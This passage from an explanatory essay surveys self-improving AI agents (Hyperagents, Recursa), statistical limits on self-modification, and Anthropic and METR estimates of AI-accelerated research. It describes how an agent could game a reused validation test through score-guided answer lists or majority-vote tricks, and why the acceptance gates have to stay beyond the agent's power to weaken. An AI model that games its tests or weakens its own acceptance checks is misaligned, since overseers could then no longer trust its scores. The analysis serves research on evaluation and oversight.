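If better meta agents produce still better ones, an experienced hyperagent should stay ahead of a new one, and perhaps increase its lead. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting both kinds edit themselves freely for 200 steps on mathematics grading. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

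The new hyperagents had therefore nearly caught up. The experienced ones had gained almost nothing from the extra time and freedom, since they had already reached 0.630 in 50 steps with frozen meta agents. Experience gave them a large head start, but there is no sign that it raised the level they could reach. This may be because both groups had little room left to improve, as ProofAutoGrader scores only 0.670. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred steps, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the cause.

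*Hyperagents* does not claim that the system accelerates its own improvement. Its measurements compare untrained meta agents with ones selected after a run, which shows that improvement skill rose but not whether the rise accelerated. To find out, one could take the meta agents from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of a run, freeze each, and measure its imp@50 from the same starting grader. If improvement were accelerating, the differences between successive values would grow, provided that the grader left enough room for improvement.

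DGM-H never uses imp@50 to decide which hyperagents to keep, but *Skill∞* (2026) builds a similar measure into its search. It scores a written procedure for improving skills by how much the skills improve under it, and then has an agent use that procedure to revise the procedure itself. Like STOP, it therefore scores an edit to the improver directly, instead of relying on a descendant that happens to do well. However, each score requires a set of complete improvement runs.

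### The tracker and the memory

The meta agents mostly made changes to themselves that a careful engineer would want. Without being asked, one meta agent wrote a performance tracker that stores every generation's score and estimates the trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. Another unrequested change made the meta agent plan according to the number of steps left, with bold redesigns early in the run and cautious repairs at the end.

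The system also wrote itself a memory that stored conclusions as well as scores. According to its notes from one run, generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only 38% of the papers it should have accepted. Generation 64 was better balanced, with 61% accuracy. Generation 66 accepted 94% of all papers and was only 52% accurate. The system concluded in its notes that words such as "fair" in the reviewer's instructions had made it lenient, and the next version used explicit grounds for rejection instead.

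Some lessons were about how to make changes. After trying to improve the reviewer by telling it to be "rigorous and critical", the system concluded that language models respond better to a structured procedure than to instructions about attitude. It then had the reviewer list a paper's weaknesses before deciding. Such a lesson can guide edits to any task agent, which may be why meta agents with lessons like this transferred well. The system meets the definition of a reflective learner here because it assessed a way of making improvements and changed how it made them.

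However, the system's notes are not always reliable. Each accuracy figure came from about 100 papers, so chance alone can easily move it by 5 points. The difference between 63% and 61% is therefore no reason to prefer generation 55. One summary also gives generation 64's rejection rate as 53%, but the other figures imply that 53% was its acceptance rate. The official evaluation would expose a note that led to much worse agents, but it does not check the notes themselves.

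Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer's success to the tracker, the memory and similar features, but they base this on reading the code. They could test it by deleting the memory from a transferred meta agent and measuring imp@50 again.

### Letting the system choose its parents

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The runs began with random selection, and at each step the newest hyperagent in the archive applied its own version of the rule. The table gives the average score over paper review and robot rewards.

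| Rule for choosing parents | Median score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Designed by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the trial shows that the system can run with an editable rule, but not that editing the rule helps.

In all five runs, the system soon wrote a version of a well-known method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

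bonus = weight × √(ln(total children + 1) / (agent's children + 1))

Suppose the archive's agents have 20 children in total and the weight is 0.3. An agent with a score of 0.9 and four children gets a bonus of 0.23, for a total of 1.13. An agent with a score of 0.7 and no children gets a bonus of 0.52, for a total of 1.22, and becomes the next parent. The system later added other bonuses, including ones for diversity and recency, and some runs explored more widely when progress stalled.

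The language model probably recalled this method from its training, since the method appeared within the first few steps, before there was much evidence about which parents were good. The system had little way to learn a better rule from experience. The tests score each hyperagent's task agent, not the parents it chooses for the next step, and the effects of a bad choice may take many generations to appear. Letting the newest hyperagent choose is also risky, because a faulty rule stays in use until another working hyperagent joins the archive.

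The evaluation remained fixed even in this trial. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces part of its evaluation during the search. It develops reviewers along with the agents they judge, but changes reviewers only at set checkpoints. A new reviewer must outperform the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then deletes every score the old reviewer gave. The fixed examples stop the reviewers from drifting and limit what a new reviewer can get credit for. In a test on writing research papers, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the system's papers, compared with 21.8% for a version of Hyperagents with a similar budget. On mathematical proofs, the system beat that version only after a search about four times as long.

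### Recursa's learners

*Recursa*, from November 2026, also aims to refine the improvement process, but it makes much less of that process editable. A learner has solvers attempt a set of tasks, diagnoses their failures, edits their instructions or skills, and keeps the edit if it repairs failures without causing new ones. It can also divide the tasks among child learners and merge their edits. The word "recursive" partly refers to this division, which would work just as well if no learner changed how it learned.

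A learner can revise its approach by examining the record of its own work. If it notices, for example, that two of its children diagnosed the same failure, it can store a reflection that leads it to divide the tasks differently next time. But it cannot rewrite the sequence of steps, the test an edit must pass or the software it runs on, whereas a hyperagent can replace its whole procedure for making edits. Recursa is a reflective learner only to the extent that its stored advice changes what its learners do within a fixed loop.

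Its results give little evidence that the advice makes the learners better at improving solvers. The tasks come from a simulated law firm with 9,288 files, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The table shows the percentage of 100 test tasks the system passed, first after it had studied the files and practised on tasks of its own, and then after each round of learning.

| Language model | Before learning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
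|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33 | 48 | 55 | 43 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 34 | 46 | 43 | 46 | 39 | 40 |

Scores rose sharply in the first round with both models, then went up and down without a clear trend. The headline results, 55% and 46%, are the highest test scores in each row, so they probably owe something to luck. The averages over the five rounds are 49% and 43%, well above the 30% and 35% that the models achieved with no preparation. Better learners might have produced further gains in later rounds, although the remaining tasks may also have been harder.

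Recursa's designers did not run the learners without their stored reflections, so the effect of the reflections is unknown. They could measure it as Zhang and colleagues measured imp@50, by giving one learner the reflections from five rounds and another an empty memory, then having both improve the same untrained solver. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) reports a similar test on another system. It froze a learned policy for discovering skills, emptied the library of skills the policy had built, and found that the policy still guided effective discovery from new starting points.

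## What test scores can show about a learner that changes itself

STOP's successors and Hyperagents produce many versions of an agent and favour those that score well. The highest score usually overstates how good that version is, because the top scorer tends to be lucky as well as good. This *selection error* grows with the number of versions tried, and it requires no tampering, unlike the rating of EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic.

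### Eighty equal variants

Suppose an agent produces 80 variants of itself and tests each on 60 tasks. Its changes have made no difference, so every variant has a 34% chance of solving any task. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a variant's score and its true success rate, is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 60) ≈ 0.06

If an agent tests 80 variants of itself and none of the changes affects its true success rate of 0.34, most variants will score between 0.28 and 0.40. The best one will be about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate on average, which puts it near 0.49, so the agent will appear to have gained 15 points.

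If someone then tests the winner on 60 new tasks, its expected score is 0.34 again, because its luck does not carry over. In 95% of such tests, the score will fall between about 0.22 and 0.46. With 600 new tasks, the range narrows to 0.30 to 0.38.

The new test is fair only until someone uses it to choose among winners of the search. For example, developers disappointed by the first result might repeat the whole search, try the next winner on the same test, and report the better result.

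| Winners tried on the second test | Best score, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.49 |

After 80 winners have been chosen, the second test is as misleading as the first. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring imp@50 because they did not use the test tasks to choose agents.

Reusing a test does more damage when earlier scores guide later attempts. Suppose an agent knows nothing about any of the 100 yes-or-no questions on a test. If it submits 81 random sets of answers, the best set will get about 62 right. The agent can score higher by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50, which leaves 81 sets that are each right about 54% of the time, and then answering each question by majority vote. The vote gets about 76 right, although the agent would still get only half of any new questions right.

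Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this trick in 2015 as an attack on machine-learning competitions. They proposed that organisers reveal a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the method returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Both methods belong to a field called adaptive data analysis. They allow a test to be reused more times before its scores become unreliable, but a test of fixed size still reaches that point eventually.

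### The models an agent can reach

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner that changes itself can still rely on what it learns from examples. The answer depends on two quantities. The *generalisation gap* is a model's error rate on new examples minus its error rate on the examples it learned from. *Capacity* is how many different patterns a set of models can fit. It is usually defined as the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way.

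In one of the paper's examples, a learner answers yes or no for numbers between −1 and 1, depending on whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times, so the capacity is *d* + 1. With degree 19, the learner can fit any labels on 20 different numbers. If those labels came from coin flips, it would make no errors on the 20 but get half of all new ones wrong, a gap of 0.5. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can reach that gap even though each step looks like progress.

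Wang, Dorchen and Jin distinguish five kinds of self-modification by what they do to the set of models the agent can reach.

| Kind | Example in a coding agent | Effect on the reachable models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Repairing code after tests instead of writing it once | Changes how the agent searches the set |
| Representational | Adding a memory or code templates | Enlarges the set |
| Architectural | Adding a planner or a verifier | Changes the set through what the new design can express |
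| Substrate | Moving to a different computing environment | None, unless it changes what the agent can compute or store |
| Metacognitive | Revising the rule that decides which edits to try | Filters which models the agent reaches |

Their main theorem is that the agent keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the union of all the sets of models it could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes has finite capacity. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to come that close to the best reachable model, wherever the examples come from.

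The proof applies classical results to this union. If its capacity is at most *K*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in it satisfies

|error on new examples − error on the *m* training examples| ≤ *c* × √((*K* + log(1/δ)) / *m*)

where *c* is a constant. The bound covers all the models at once, so it doesn't matter which changes the agent makes, or how many. If the capacity is unlimited, then for any *m* there are 2*m* examples that the reachable models can label in every possible way. Suppose coin flips decide the labels. The learner sees at most half of the examples and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of them wrong, although some reachable model gets them all right. No number of examples is therefore enough.

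The theorem uses the union because limiting the capacity of each set separately would not be enough. An agent that holds one model at a time has zero capacity at every step, but if it can replace that model with any other, the union's capacity has no limit.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out very little. An agent whose editable program can never exceed 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, has a capacity of at most 800,000, so the guarantee always holds. But with only a few hundred tasks to learn from, the formula would allow any gap. The guarantee's practical value therefore depends on how large the capacity is compared with the amount of data.

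### A rule with two gates

The paper's rule for accepting changes takes this into account by setting a cap on capacity, *K*(*m*), that depends on the number of training examples. An agent accepts a change only if it passes both of these gates:

1. **Validation:** the new version's error rate on a separate validation test is lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. **Capacity:** every model available after the change belongs to a reference set with a capacity of at most *K*(*m*), which the designer chose before anyone saw the validation test.

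Here ε is the largest likely error in the test score of any model in the reference set. The test may make the current version look worse by ε and the new one look better by ε, so a lead of 2ε + τ means a real improvement of at least τ. Requiring this lead also limits how many times the agent can change. If its error rate starts at 0.66, the best model in the reference set has an error rate of 0.40, and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 13 changes.

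This safety requires a demanding test. If the agent commits to the 80 variants in advance, a standard calculation that covers all of them with 95% confidence gives an ε of about 0.26 for 60 tasks, so a variant would need a lead of 52 points to be accepted. The rule would correctly reject the lucky variant that scored 0.49, but it would usually also reject a variant that was truly 30 points better. The required lead falls to about 13 points with 1,000 tasks and about 4 with 10,000.

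The agent can use one validation test for many decisions because ε covers every model in the reference set. This should hold even if earlier results influence which edits it proposes, although the paper's appendix calls for extra protection in that case. But once the agent can add candidates to the set, ε no longer covers them all. A wide enough set will include a program that lists the answers to the 60 validation tasks, and a search guided by scores could build such a list much as the majority vote did. Covering every such program would require an ε so large that no lead could certify an improvement.

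The validation gate also rejects changes that improve performance only later. For example, the gate would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent. The success-story criterion can keep such changes if they stay in place long enough.

These guarantees hold only while the agent cannot weaken the gates. Wang, Dorchen and Jin recognise that this leads to a regress, since whatever protects the gates also needs protection. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the limit on capacity, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. Under the third option, the limit itself must still stay fixed.

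### Why a better update rule is not enough

As long as the capacity of its models remains unlimited, an agent that has lost its guarantee cannot recover it by changing how it learns from examples. The coin-flip argument applies to every learner, because no method can predict flips it hasn't seen. A learner that switches update rules is still a single learner, so the argument applies to it too.

However, the lost guarantee is that the learner will come close to the best model in the set. A suitable update rule can still keep the generalisation gap small. Even a learner that ignores its data and always answers "no" has an average gap of zero, no matter how many of its answers are wrong.

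The paper proves a more useful result for learners that adjust their parameters in small steps:

expected gap ≤ (2*LG*/*m*) × *M*e^(β*M*)

*M* is the total size of all the steps, and *L*, *G* and β limit how sharply the error measure can change as the parameters move. If *L*, *G* and β all equal 1 and there are 1,000 examples, an *M* of 1 keeps the expected gap below about 0.005. An *M* of 5 gives a bound of about 1.5, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. The result also assumes that replacing one training example would not alter the sequence of steps. A reflective learner that adjusts its steps based on how training is going may violate this assumption.

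### What the assumptions leave out

The theorems assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent breaks this assumption if it chooses its own exercises or if its actions affect its later tasks. The analysis also considers one kind of change at a time, whereas a coding agent may change its tools, memory and workflow in a single edit. Changes that are harmless separately may together give the agent unlimited capacity. A designer would have to limit their combined capacity, and the paper leaves open how to calculate such a limit.

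The guarantee is also for the worst case. Large neural networks often do well on new data although their capacity is far too high for these bounds to explain why, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept. An agent that crosses their boundary may therefore continue to learn well, but without a general guarantee. Even inside the boundary, the guarantee covers only errors on the task, so an agent could satisfy it without getting any better at improving itself.

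### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

AI companies have a similar problem when their models help measure how much those models contribute to research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a measure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work AI does without human involvement. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

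Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 automation, and none had reached level 5. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

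The separate evaluator does not have to defend the investigator's conclusions, but the two may share the same blind spots. If a later Claude rates tasks more generously, the index will rise even if the work stays the same. Small changes can also have large effects, because the index counts only tasks that reach level 4. Suppose no tasks reach that level, but 25 out of 100 are just below it. If Claude gets slightly better at those 25, or the evaluator becomes slightly more lenient, the index jumps from 0 to 25%. People could check whether the evaluator has become more lenient by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from.

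According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there are no standard methods. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures.

### Share of work and rate of progress

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how fast research is progressing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

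speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude instead helped people do everything twice as fast but led none of it, the pace would double while the index stayed at zero. Staff may also give Claude tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which raises its share of the work but may add little progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

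Anthropic's estimates of its pace rose much less than the index. In July, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The share of work led by Claude had grown more than 26-fold by August, when Anthropic did not yet believe that its pace had doubled.

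### An outside estimate

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a check that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published in November based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. By October, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

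The pace can double without AI alone having doubled it. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This falls short of a doubling, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include one. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

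Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, about 12 times their productivity without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. By Amdahl's law, someone who works 12 times as fast on 55% of a job and no faster on the rest finishes the whole job only about twice as fast.

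METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Selection error could also make progress look faster than it is. If AI lets a company try 800 variants instead of 80, the best score in the 60-task example rises from about 0.49 to 0.53 without any real improvement. Benchmarks with more tasks reduce this error, but developers increase it when they keep choosing models by the same benchmarks.

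Outsiders can check little of this. METR reached its conclusions independently, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
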